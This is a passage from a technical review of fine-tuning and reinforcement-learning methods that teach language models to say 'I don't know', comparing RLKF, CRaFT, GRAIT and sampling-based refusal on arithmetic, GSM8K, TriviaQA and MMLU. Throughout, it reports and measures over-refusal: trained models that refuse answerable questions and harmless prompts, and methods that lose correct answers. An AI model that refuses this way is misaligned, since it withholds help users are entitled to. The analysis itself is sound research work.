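| SFT | 52.4 | 37.8 | 61.2 | 29.4 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 | −0.5 |
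| PPO, rule-based reward | 27.6 | 32.4 | 51.6 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 40.4 | 33.6 | −4.9 |
| PPO, general preferences | 27.4 | 40.9 | 49.1 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 57.1 | 36.4 | −1.6 |
| RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 56.5 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 3.5 |

SFT beat RLKF on arithmetic by both overall measures, mostly because it made the model better at calculating. It trained the model on the better replies from the arithmetic pairs, and so on correct answers that the model had previously produced only some of the time. The SFT model refused 10% of the questions. The RLKF model refused 56%, which cut wrong answers from 59.4% to 11.9% but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. When the RLKF model answered, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the SFT model.

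The model trained with RLKF also refused harder operations more often: 4% of additions, 57% of subtractions, 73% of divisions and 90% of multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none of the multiplications and got half of them wrong. However, a model could produce much of RLKF's refusal pattern by learning which operations to avoid, which would help little on word problems.

### Why GSM8K was not a held-out test

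Xu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor GSM8K result to overfitting and conclude that RLKF generalises better. RLKF scored 41.5 on reliability and SFT scored 20.8, but most of that gap arises because SFT refused 80% of the problems and RLKF refused only 43%. If both models had refused those shares at random, their reliability scores would still have differed by about 18 points.

The gap in THS is only 4 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and if the experiment used them all, RLKF's score of 3.5 has a standard error of about 1.3. The model probably chose its refusals better than chance, but not by much. A model that kept every correct answer and refused everything else would score 24.6.

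RLKF also had an advantage in its training data. Both its reward model pairs and its PPO training included GSM8K questions, while SFT and rule-based PPO used only arithmetic. The test problems were new to all of the models, but GSM8K was a held-out domain only for SFT and rule-based PPO.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses agreement to improve accuracy rather than to teach refusal, reports results separately for two situations. In the first, a model trains on unlabelled questions from the target benchmark, so any gain may come from adapting to that benchmark. In the second, the training questions don't overlap with the test benchmarks. RLKF's GSM8K result is closer to the first.

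The other PPO models help narrow down the explanation. The rule-based model had a THS of −4.9 on GSM8K, so reinforcement learning on arithmetic didn't transfer by itself. The model trained with general preferences used the same questions as RLKF and scored −1.6, so training on GSM8K questions wasn't enough. RLKF used both those questions and a reward model trained to reward refusals.

Two missing experiments would separate the effect of the method from that of the data: RLKF without GSM8K questions and SFT with them. Xu and colleagues left the GSM8K questions out of SFT because they had no answer key for them, but Tjandra and colleagues later built SFT targets without one, using only the agreement among a model's sampled answers.

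### What the unlabelled questions taught the reward model

The closest available evidence comes from tests of the reward model. Xu and colleagues trained it on four combinations of data, then used GSM8K's answer key to check how often it preferred the right reply.

| Training data | Model always right: prefers answer to refusal | Model never right: prefers refusal to wrong answer | Model sometimes right: prefers correct to wrong answer | All pairs |
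|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences | 95.0 | 27.3 | 73.0 | 51.6 |
| General + GSM8K pairs | 42.9 | 56.3 | 52.0 | 53.4 |
| General + arithmetic pairs | 91.6 | 41.6 | 71.2 | 57.9 |
| General + both | 70.6 | 64.9 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

When trained on general preferences alone, the reward model scored a refusal above a wrong answer only 27.3% of the time, so PPO with this reward would encourage guessing. A milder form of this bias persists in more recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty, such as "I think".

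Training on arithmetic pairs raised the figure to only 41.6%, so the reward model still usually preferred a wrong answer to a refusal on GSM8K problems beyond the language model's ability. Adding unlabelled GSM8K questions raised the figure to 64.9%.

But those questions also raised the share of refusals the reward model preferred on problems where the language model knew the answer, from 8.4% to 29.4%. With arithmetic pairs alone, the reward model preferred refusals 33 percentage points more often on problems the language model never got right than on those it always got right. With both kinds of pair, this difference hardly changed, at 36 points.

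The GSM8K questions therefore seem to have made the reward model more likely to prefer refusals in general, but little better at telling the problems apart. This still raised its overall score from 57.9% to 67.1%, because problems that the language model never got right outnumbered those it always got right. The averages in the table imply a ratio of more than five to one.

When trained on GSM8K pairs without the arithmetic pairs, the reward model could barely distinguish problems the language model never got right from those it always got right. It preferred refusals on 56.3% of the former and 57.1% of the latter. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the agreement labels. The arithmetic pairs, which had an answer key, widened the difference between the two groups from 22 points to 33, so some of what the reward model learned from them carried over to GSM8K.

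If a developer knows where a model will be used, unlabelled questions from that domain seem to be an easy way to set how readily it refuses there. Adding a constant to the reward for every refusal might have the same effect, though the developer would need some labelled questions to find the right constant. Neither approach helps with domains the developer didn't anticipate, and testing the model on the adapted domain can't show how it would behave in them.

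Unlabelled questions from other domains may help there. Ni and colleagues took EliCal's agreement signals from five datasets of factual questions, and EliCal still beat answer-key training on MMLU. That is better evidence of transfer than RLKF's GSM8K result, although it concerns confidence scores, not refusals.

Some kinds of refusal generalize from very little training data. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on one unlabelled prompt that referred to a missing question. The model then scored 76.2 on unanswerable questions, compared with 49.8 after training on a solvable version of the prompt, and its score on answerable questions was 91.5 either way. But those unanswerable questions lack a premise, which a model can detect from the text, whereas a question about an obscure fact looks complete whether or not the model can answer it.

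### Simpler alternatives: fixed rewards and repeated sampling

Rule-based PPO uses fixed rewards instead of a reward model: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing when *p* is above 0.5. Later three-valued rewards share this threshold, as *TIAR* (2026) points out.

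On arithmetic, this version had a THS of 7.9, compared with 24.7 for RLKF. The learned reward looks much better, but RLKF also used 10,000 extra questions with an answer key to train its reward model. The size of the penalty could also matter. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on GSM8K with a similar reward kept answering until the penalty for errors passed a critical value.

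A developer can also skip this training and have the model refuse whenever its sampled answers disagree. Xu and colleagues tried this with five samples per question, using ChatGPT to extract the final answer from each. This takes ten model calls per question, compared with one for RLKF.

| | Arithmetic: correct | Wrong | THS | GSM8K: correct | Wrong | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLKF | 31.9 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 40.4 | 3.5 |
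| Agreement between five samples | 37.9 | 20.1 | 25.7 | 20.1 | 22.9 | 12.5 |

RLKF and agreement performed about equally on arithmetic, but agreement did much better on GSM8K, with more correct answers and little more than half as many wrong ones. The untrained model's samples evidently contained a useful signal about which problems it could solve, and RLKF taught the model to act on only a small part of it. However, the comparison favours sampling, because taking the most common answer can correct an occasional mistake and because Xu and colleagues chose the agreement threshold using 100 validation problems from each dataset.

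R-Tuning-U beat agreement between samples in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but the model they sampled had already had ordinary fine-tuning, which may have made its guesses more uniform.

The main drawback of sampling is the computation it requires. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) used a similar rule, refusing unless at least four of seven answers agreed, and needed eight calls and about 5,400 tokens per question. Asking the model to state its own confidence takes less computation but worked badly for Xu and colleagues. Their two versions had reliability scores of 11.1 and 18.0 on GSM8K and answered fewer than 5% of the problems correctly.

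For short factual answers, the probability a model assigns to its own words is a better low-compute signal. Asaria and colleagues found that it separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73 to 0.86 on six models, where 0.5 is chance, and it requires generating only one answer. It may work less well on GSM8K, because much of the probability of a long worked solution depends on wording unrelated to whether the result is correct.

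## CRaFT: labels that become wrong during fine-tuning

Most of the methods so far label every question before training and keep those labels throughout, although training changes which questions the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues blame over-refusal partly on these outdated labels and partly on similar questions that carry opposite labels. Their method, CRaFT, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025 and filters out examples of both kinds before fine-tuning. It beat plain correctness labels in all their tests. With the newer of their two models, though, it did worse than a simple prompt on one held-out dataset.

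### Two kinds of conflict in the training data

Zhu and colleagues cite the Idk experiments as evidence of over-refusal, but they mistake the share of questions labelled known for the model's starting accuracy. They report a drop on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%, when the real drop is about twice as large. Their starting figure for Natural Questions, 24.65%, is wrong for the same reason. Part of the loss also comes from the strict threshold that Cheng and colleagues used, which is a simpler cause than conflicting labels.

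Zhu and colleagues call the first problem *static conflict*. In their example, a model is asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in, and then the same about Chicago Rockford International Airport. It answers "Chicago" both times, which is right for O'Hare and wrong for Rockford. Correctness labels therefore pair the O'Hare question with an answer and the Rockford question with "I don't know", although the model represents the two questions almost identically. Training on the Rockford question can then make the model refuse the O'Hare one.

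To measure this, they take the model's hidden state for each question, a long list of numbers from its last layer, and compare questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. For every question with a refusal as its target, they find the most similar question with an answer as its target. The conflict rate for similar samples (CRSS) is

CRSS = (refusal questions whose closest match has a similarity above *t*) / (all refusal questions).

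If 300 of 1,000 refusal questions have such a match, the rate is 0.3. Zhu and colleagues set *t* to 0.97 and found many conflicts when they labeled questions by correctness alone, and far fewer when they also selected questions by how certain the model was.

The rate is an imperfect measure of harm because it counts pairs that look alike, and Zhu and colleagues did not trace any particular over-refusal to such a pair. It also tends to fall when the set of answered questions gets smaller, since there are fewer possible matches. And a similarity of 0.97 can mean different degrees of likeness in different models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states for pairs of answerable requests with matching topics and wording, and found an average similarity of 0.94 in Llama-3-8B and 0.99 in Qwen2.5-7B.

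Certainty helps because a model that represents two questions alike will tend to spread its answers similarly on both, though their correct answers can differ, as they do for the two airports. This difference in correct answers is a better explanation than the one Zhu and colleagues give in their appendix, that the probability of the correct answer can jump suddenly when the hidden state changes a little. That probability is a smooth function of the hidden state, and the appendix derives its gradient.

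The second problem, *dynamic conflict*, is that a label can become wrong during fine-tuning. One training question was how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The initial model answered "one", but the correct answer was "three", so the training target became "I don't know". If the model becomes more likely to answer "three" during training, the fixed target still trains it to refuse.

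### How CRaFT selects its training data

CRaFT tries to predict which labels will go stale by running a short trial of fine-tuning first. The full procedure is:

1. Measure the starting model's correctness (μ) and certainty (σ) on every training question. For open questions, the model gives ten answers at temperature 1. Correctness is the share that match the answer key, and certainty is the average similarity between pairs of answers, as judged by a small model that compares sentences. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right option, and certainty is the negative entropy of the four options' probabilities.
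2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for three epochs on 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly. Zhu and colleagues call this *rehearsal training*.
3. Measure the copy in the same way and calculate the change in correctness, Δμ = μ after rehearsal − μ before.
4. Treat questions at or above a correctness threshold as known. Among the others, drop those whose correctness rose.
5. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the remaining unknown questions with the lowest. Replace the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". There are four refusals for every answer.
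6. Discard the copy and fine-tune the starting model on the selected data.

Rehearsal uses well-known questions so that it doesn't teach new facts. This choice is well supported, since Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on known facts left other known facts intact. But refusals make up 80% of the final training data and none of the rehearsal data. For LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, the final training also used a learning rate eight times that of rehearsal. Rehearsal may therefore be poor at predicting which labels will become wrong during the final training.

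The extra measurement also takes a lot of compute. Sampling ten answers to each of the 87,622 TriviaQA training questions, both before and after rehearsal, means generating about 1.75 million answers.

The four invented examples below show how the selection would work with a correctness threshold of 0.5 and a limit of one answer and one refusal.

| Question | μ before | μ after | Δμ | Certainty before | Outcome |
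|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Norway? | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | Answer |
| Which river flows through Leeds? | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.55 | Dropped, correctness rose |
| Who was Lord Mayor of Leeds in 1931? | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.30 | Refusal |
| In which town is London Southend Airport? | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.88 | Dropped, too certain |

Labeling by correctness alone would have made the last three questions refusal examples. CRaFT drops the river question because the model seems to be learning to answer it. It drops the airport question because the model answers "London" nine times out of ten, which makes the question look like one the model can answer.

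Dropping such questions reduces static conflict, but it also means the model is trained on few refusals for questions it confidently answers wrong. Agreement labels have the same problem.

The published formulas appear to contain some misprints. The formula for the change in correctness subtracts the starting model's certainty instead of its correctness. In the river example, this would give 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, and the question would stay in the training data as a refusal even though the model had improved on it. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is never above zero, so the result could never be negative and CRaFT would have no refusals left to train on.

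The description of the final selection also reads as if both the answers and the refusals came from the known questions. In Zhu and colleagues' extended version, one line of the algorithm appears to take the answered examples from the unknown group. The algorithm in the AAAI version correctly takes the answered examples from the known group and the refusals from the unknown group.

The paper also gives two different rules for filtering unknown questions, which could affect the results. The algorithm keeps an unknown question only if its correctness fell, but according to a figure caption, CRaFT excludes questions whose correctness rose. The rules differ when correctness stays the same. If a question has no correct answers in ten samples, its correctness can't fall, so the algorithm as printed would always drop it. The TriviaQA questions used to teach refusal would then all be ones the model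 sometimes gets right, and the clearest gaps in its knowledge would be missing. The caption's rule would keep questions that stay at zero. Zhu and colleagues have released their code, which should show which rule they used.

### How many labels go stale

Zhu and colleagues counted how many weak questions, those with a correctness below 0.5, improved after rehearsal. The counts are for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

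| Rehearsal examples | MMLU: improved, of 5,175 weak questions | TriviaQA: improved, of 42,457 weak questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,318 (64%) | 5,102 (12%) |
| 500 | 3,252 (63%) | – |
| 1,000 | 3,571 (69%) | 5,034 (12%) |
| 1,629 | 3,551 (69%) | – |
| 3,000 | – | 5,061 (12%) |
| 8,000 | – | 9,553 (22%) |

The main text gives only the 69% figure, which makes stale labels look very common because it counts any rise in the probability of the right option, however small. A question counts as "improved" if that probability goes from 0.10 to 0.11, although the model would still choose a wrong option.

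Most of the rises on MMLU were probably of this kind. The weak questions make up 37% of the dataset, so learning to answer 69% of them would have raised the model's accuracy by about 25 points. Ordinary SFT on 5,000 MMLU questions raised accuracy on new ones only from 66.8% to 69.5%. The known questions moved the other way, with only 13% of the 8,867 that started at 0.5 or above rising. Some had little room to rise, but a model whose confidence had simply dropped on all its answers would show much the same pattern.

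On TriviaQA, the main concern is that the apparent improvement could be due to chance, because each measurement uses only ten sampled answers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and training doesn't change this. A second batch of ten answers will contain more correct ones than the first about 39% of the time. If 30% of the weak questions were like this and the model never got the rest right, about 12% would appear to improve. Zhu and colleagues found the same share, and it didn't change between 200 and 3,000 rehearsal examples, as it would if most of it were noise. Measuring the untrained model twice would give the noise level, but they don't report such a test.

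The rise to 22% with 8,000 examples is less likely to be due to chance, but it may still reflect a change in how the model words its answers. The labels require an exact match with the answer key, so a right answer inside a long sentence counts as wrong. Training on short answers could fix this without adding any knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues similarly interpret improvement on facts a model already knew as learning the format of the task.

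*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite change, from known to unknown, and shows how large format effects can be. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions lowered its exact-match score on TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, but hardly changed its accuracy on the same facts in multiple-choice form. The paper also examines 300 questions that the model answered correctly only before training. For 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format, and putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers. Exact-match labels would have changed from known to unknown for all 300.

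How much a model's real ability changes also depends on the kind of training. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions in several ways. Before training, the model correctly answered 38.7% of the questions there and 55.8% of the held-out biomedical questions in BioASQ. After ordinary SFT, these figures were 40.0% and 53.4%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised them to 56.3% and 66.0%. These net changes can hide gains and losses that cancel out, but they suggest that far more "unknown" labels become wrong under reinforcement learning than under the SFT that CRaFT uses.

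### Results on familiar and held-out datasets

Zhu and colleagues trained models on MMLU and tested them on other MMLU questions and on ARC-c, a held-out set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. They trained separate models on TriviaQA and held out Natural Questions for testing. The table gives the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), on which random refusal scores 0.

| Model | Method | MMLU | ARC-c (held out) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (held out) |
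|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Prompt only | 3.9 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| | Ordinary SFT | 1.2 | 1.2 | −3.7 | −2.5 |
| | Correctness labels | 11.3 | 11.1 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| | CRaFT | 12.5 | 12.6 | 23.3 | 6.5 |
| | CRaFT without rehearsal | 13.0 | 13.5 | 21.1 | 5.2 |
| | CRaFT without certainty | 11.5 | 13.9 | 20.1 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Prompt only | 15.6 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| | Ordinary SFT | 8.0 | −1.3 | −21.8 | −11.7 |
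| | Correctness labels | 20.4 | 12.2 | 18.8 | −0.1 |
| | CRaFT | 34.0 | 21.4 | 21.5 | 0.4 |
| | CRaFT without rehearsal | 27.2 | 13.9 | 12.8 | −5.8 |
| | CRaFT without certainty | 25.0 | 6.5 | 20.5 | −0.1 |

CRaFT beat correctness labels in all eight comparisons, although four of the gaps were smaller than 2 points. The largest gains were for LLaMA3-8B on multiple-choice questions. These gains carried over to ARC-c, but ARC-c is fairly similar to MMLU, since they have the same format and both include school science.

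On Natural Questions, CRaFT with LLaMA3-8B scored 0.4, while the untrained model with a prompt to admit ignorance scored 5.0. Compared with the prompt, CRaFT reduced wrong answers from 38.6% to 27.5%, but it reduced correct answers slightly more, from 31.1% to 19.0%. With 3,610 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the prompt's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

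The row for ordinary SFT suggests why this happened. Training LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA answers, with no refusals, lowered its accuracy on the Natural Questions items it answered from 40% to 30%. CRaFT's refusals made up for this loss but added little more. LLaMA2-7B lost much less from ordinary SFT, and for that model CRaFT stayed slightly ahead of the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a way to reduce over-refusal, but in seven of the eight comparisons, training with CRaFT produced fewer correct answers than training with correctness labels. CRaFT scored higher in those seven because it also produced fewer wrong answers. It made the model more cautious and probably increased the number of correct answers lost to refusal.

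Some of CRaFT's lead with LLaMA3-8B on MMLU may come from this extra caution. Training on correctness labels reduced the starting model's wrong answers by 11.5 points and its correct answers by 2.9. CRaFT reduced wrong answers by another 12.0 points and correct answers by another 10.6. This further reduction lost far more correct answers for each wrong one removed, but still fewer than refusing at random would have. A model trained on correctness labels might show similar reductions if developers made it equally cautious. Comparing the two at the same refusal rate would show how much CRaFT's selection adds.

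### What the ablations support

Zhu and colleagues removed each part of CRaFT in turn. With LLaMA3-8B, the full method scored highest on all four datasets. With LLaMA2-7B, removing either part gave a higher score on ARC-c, and removing rehearsal also gave a slightly higher score on MMLU.

In the CRaFT paper's results for LLaMA3-8B on open questions, selecting by certainty without rehearsal lowered THS from 18.8 to 12.8 on TriviaQA and from −0.1 to −5.8 on Natural Questions. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that selecting by certainty helps on both kinds of question, even without rehearsal. The scores may have fallen because this selection removes the confident mistakes from the refusal data, so the model goes on making them.

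The ARC-c results are too noisy to separate the effects of the two parts. LLaMA3-8B starts with about four correct answers for every wrong one, so each wrong answer cancels out about four correct ones in THS. With 1,172 test questions, a score of 21.4 has a standard error of roughly 5 points. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other amounts of rehearsal data.

| Rehearsal examples | MMLU (THS) | ARC-c (THS) |
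|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 13.9 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 28.4 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| 1,629 | 31.2 | 13.9 |

The main results use 1,000 examples, which was the best of the four sizes on both datasets. With 500 or 1,629 examples, rehearsal did not improve results on ARC-c. The equivalent scores for LLaMA2-7B on open questions varied much less, from 23.2 to 23.9 on TriviaQA and from 6.2 to 6.7 on Natural Questions.

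The rehearsal filter made its clearest difference with LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, where it raised THS from 12.8 to 21.5. Removing stale labels was probably not the reason. Training on fewer needless refusals should make a model answer more questions, but the filter raised the refusal rate from 33% to 46% and reduced correct answers from 49.1% to 43.5%. The filter raised THS in six of the eight comparisons, and in all six the model refused more and gave fewer correct answers.

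The filter may instead work by changing the mix of refusal examples. Questions the model sometimes gets right are the most likely to rise by chance, so dropping every question that rose removes many borderline cases. If Zhu and colleagues followed the algorithm as printed, the filter also removed every question with no correct answers. A useful control would drop the same number of questions based on a second measurement of the untrained model. If this worked equally well, rehearsal would be unnecessary.

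The size of the training set may also have changed. A set of 5,000 MMLU examples with four refusals per answer contains 4,000 refusals, but at a threshold of 0.5 the filter leaves only 1,604 of LLaMA3-8B's 5,175 weak questions. Zhu and colleagues must have used a higher threshold, repeated some questions or trained on fewer refusals. In either of the last two cases, the runs with and without rehearsal differ in more than the filter.

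### CRaFT on three models in 2026

Son and colleagues needed models that refuse both unsafe requests and questions they cannot answer, and they used CRaFT for the unanswerable questions. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all from 2024, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. The THS values below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Model | Dataset | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | THS |
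|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 63.1 → 51.6 | 19.8 → 8.7 | 23.7 |
| | Natural Questions | 26.5 → 18.3 | 42.1 → 21.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 45.3 → 43.8 | 30.3 → 11.0 | 27.4 |
| | Natural Questions | 13.1 → 15.6 | 52.1 → 30.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 68.2 → 53.3 | 19.6 → 9.2 | 21.1 |
| | Natural Questions | 26.3 → 20.3 | 33.9 → 24.4 | 1.4 |

If Son and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, as Zhu and colleagues did, then Natural Questions was again held out, and the pattern is the same, with a clear gain on the training dataset and a smaller one elsewhere. Llama-3-8B did better on Natural Questions in this experiment than in the original work, but the starting model already refused 31% of those questions. The experiment didn't test plain correctness labels, so it can't show whether CRaFT's selection was responsible for the gains.

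The training had side effects outside factual questions. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 65.5% to 42.3% for Llama and from 62.6% to 37.5% for Qwen. The refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe rose from 26.4% to 59.6% for Llama and from 35.3% to 54.8% for Qwen. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy fell only slightly, and it refused fewer of the harmless prompts than before.

A second round of training on safety data, which included harmless requests that the model should answer, largely reversed this damage. GSM8K accuracy rose to 66.6% for Llama and 70.1% for Qwen, and refusals of harmless prompts fell to 15.2% and 18.2%. Reversing the order of the two rounds left Llama refusing 74.8% of the harmless prompts and 81.5% of Natural Questions. Developers who add refusal training to an existing model therefore have reason to check unrelated tasks too and to consider the order of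 training.

### Updating labels during training

CRaFT predicts once which labels will become wrong, then keeps the training data fixed. Several later methods, including KARL, don't need this prediction because they measure the model again as it trains. These methods use reinforcement learning, where the model already generates several answers to each question, so a new label takes little extra computation. With SFT, developers would have to stop training and sample the answers separately.

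Like KARL, *REIN* (2026) labels a question as known if at least one sampled answer is correct. It describes this label as an estimate for the current version of the model, not proof that the knowledge is present or absent. The estimate also depends on the number of samples and how the model generates them, so a label can change between steps even when the model's knowledge hasn't. CRaFT's TriviaQA counts have the same noise problem.

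*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives some idea of how reliable such labels are. It samples eight answers per question from Qwen3-4B without search tools and again labels a question known if at least one is correct. Questions labelled known averaged 5.0 correct answers early in training and 5.2 late in training. Only 18.1% of them had a single correct answer early on, and 16.7% did later, so most of the "known" labels did not result from one lucky guess. These figures cover only the questions labelled known at each point, so they don't show how many questions changed label.

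Another option is to delay the refusal training until the model's abilities have stopped changing much. *BAPO* (2026), a method for models that search for information, gives no reward for refusing until the model's progress levels off. Even then, it withholds the reward on questions where the sampled answers still vary widely, since the model may be close to finding the right one. If a group of samples contains no correct answer, the method draws more samples.

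A fixed threshold can go out of date, as a label can. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) rewards a refusal in proportion to τ − β, where β is the model's accuracy on the current batch of questions and τ is a threshold. With τ fixed at 0.4, a refusal earns a positive reward when accuracy is 30% but a negative one when it is 60%. As the model improved, it would learn to guess on hard questions it should still refuse. To prevent this, the method raises τ steadily from 0.4 to 1.0 over 400 training steps.

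## Choosing training examples by the model's gradients and hidden states

CRaFT chooses its training questions by comparing the model's answers before and after a trial run. Two later methods instead use the model's gradients (GRAIT) or its hidden states (GeoDe). Gradients indicate how training on one question would change the model's replies to others. Both methods still need an answer key, and both usually beat R-Tuning. Much of their gain seems to come from leaving out borderline questions. GRAIT's gain on open questions did not extend to Natural Questions.

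### How GRAIT uses gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, set out to reduce wrong answers and over-refusal together. Several of them had also worked on CRaFT.

The gradient of a training example lists how much its loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. A training step on example *a*, with learning rate η, moves the weights against that example's gradient, g(a). The loss on another example *b* then changes by about

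−η × g(a) · g(b).

The dot product g(a) · g(b) multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If it is positive, training on *a* also lowers the loss on *b*. GRAIT uses this as follows:

1. Measure the starting model's correctness on each question, as CRaFT does, and treat questions below 0.5 as unknown.
2. Calculate the gradient g(x) for each question with "I don't know" as the target, including the known questions. To save memory and compute, use only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and compress the result.
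3. Average these gradients over the unknown questions to get ḡᵤ, and over the known questions to get ḡₖ.
4. Keep the unknown questions with the highest *refusal influence*, g(x) · ḡᵤ, and the known questions with the highest correctness. There are four refusals for every answer.
5. Calculate each refusal's *stable influence*, s(x) = g(x) · (ḡᵤ − ḡₖ), and give it the weight exp(s(x)/τ), divided by the average of that quantity over all the refusals. The constant τ is 0.05. Answers have a weight of 1.
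6. Fine-tune the starting model on the weighted data.

Step 4 favours examples that teach the model to refuse unknown questions in general. Step 5 gives less weight to examples that would also make it refuse known questions. Suppose a model had only two parameters, with ḡᵤ = (0.3, 0.1) and ḡₖ = (0.3, 0). Questions with gradients (0.4, 0) and (0.3, 0.3) both have a refusal influence of 0.12. Their stable influences are 0 and 0.03, so the second question gets exp(0.03/0.05), or about 1.8, times the weight of the first.

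The weights average 1, so they leave the overall balance of refusals and answers roughly unchanged. The paper also states that they sum to 1, which contradicts its formula and would give the refusals almost no influence.

The derivation assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so it gives no reason to expect transfer to a new domain. It also assumes that whatever makes "I don't know" more likely makes the correct answer less likely by a matching amount, but both can become more likely if wrong answers become less likely. GRAIT calculates the gradients only once, so it can't account for changes during training, a limitation that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

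They also found that there is a limit to what the weights can do, because on MMLU the examples that most encouraged refusal of unknown questions usually encouraged refusal of known ones too (correlation 0.886).

### GRAIT's results on familiar and held-out questions

The experiments use the same models and datasets as CRaFT's, with 5,000 training examples from MMLU or 10,000 from TriviaQA. All scores below are Truthful Helpfulness Scores (THS). The printed scores for R-Tuning and GRAIT with LLaMA2-7B on Natural Questions don't match the reported rates of correct and wrong answers, so the table gives recalculated values.

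| Model | Method | MMLU | ARC-c (held out) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Prompt only | 3.9 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| | R-Tuning | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.0 | −2.2 |
| | CRaFT | 12.5 | 12.6 | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| | GRAIT | 20.1 | 24.2 | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| | GRAIT without gradient selection | 10.3 | 11.0 | 9.6 | −1.9 |
| | GRAIT without weights | 20.0 | 22.8 | 20.6 | 0.5 |
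| LLaMA3-8B | Prompt only | 15.7 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| | R-Tuning | 20.4 | 12.2 | −0.5 | −25.6 |
| | CRaFT | 34.0 | 21.4 | 2.0 | −12.0 |
| | GRAIT | 36.4 | 34.3 | 18.5 | −4.4 |
| | GRAIT without gradient selection | 20.9 | 11.5 | −0.2 | −25.0 |
| | GRAIT without weights | 35.5 | 33.6 | 17.4 | −4.8 |

GRAIT beat the other methods on MMLU, TriviaQA and ARC-c. Scores on ARC-c are noisy, but a lead of about 12 points with both models is unlikely to be chance. On Natural Questions, the untrained model with a cautious prompt did better than GRAIT. LLaMA3-8B got 40% of these questions right before training. After GRAIT, it answered fewer of them and only 36% of its answers were right, so refusing at random would have worked better.

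GRAIT's lead over CRaFT on open questions also depends on the training setup. With both models, CRaFT scored higher on TriviaQA and Natural Questions in its own paper than GRAIT does in the GRAIT paper. For the latter, Zhu and colleagues retrained the open-question models with LoRA, and CRaFT's scores dropped by 5 to 20 points. GRAIT may just work better with that setup. The multiple-choice comparison is more reliable, because CRaFT's scores on those questions are the same in both papers.

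GRAIT gave fewer correct answers than R-Tuning in all eight comparisons, so it did not reduce over-refusal. It scored higher because it gave far fewer wrong answers. With LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, GRAIT got 50.4% of questions right and 6.9% wrong, while R-Tuning got 63.9% right and 21.6% wrong. GRAIT's weights helped a little, raising correct answers by 0.3 to 1.7 points and THS by up to 1.4 points.

### Whether the gradients explain the gain

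GRAIT differs from R-Tuning in which questions it keeps. Both used a four-to-one ratio of refusals to answers, so the ratio can't explain GRAIT's lead, and GRAIT doesn't correct any labels. The choice of *known* questions mattered a great deal. The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B with three ways of choosing them.

| Known questions kept | MMLU: correct | Wrong | THS | ARC-c: correct | Wrong | THS |
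|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness (GRAIT) | 50.4 | 6.9 | 36.4 | 70.2 | 8.7 | 34.3 |
| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 78.7 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0 | 25.3 | 12.9 | 79.7 | 19.0 | −0.2 |

When its known questions were chosen at random, GRAIT scored 20.0 on MMLU, about the same as R-Tuning's 20.4, even though it still used gradients to choose its refusal examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that barely known questions resemble unknown ones, so training teaches the model to answer some questions and refuse similar ones, a problem CRaFT calls static conflict.

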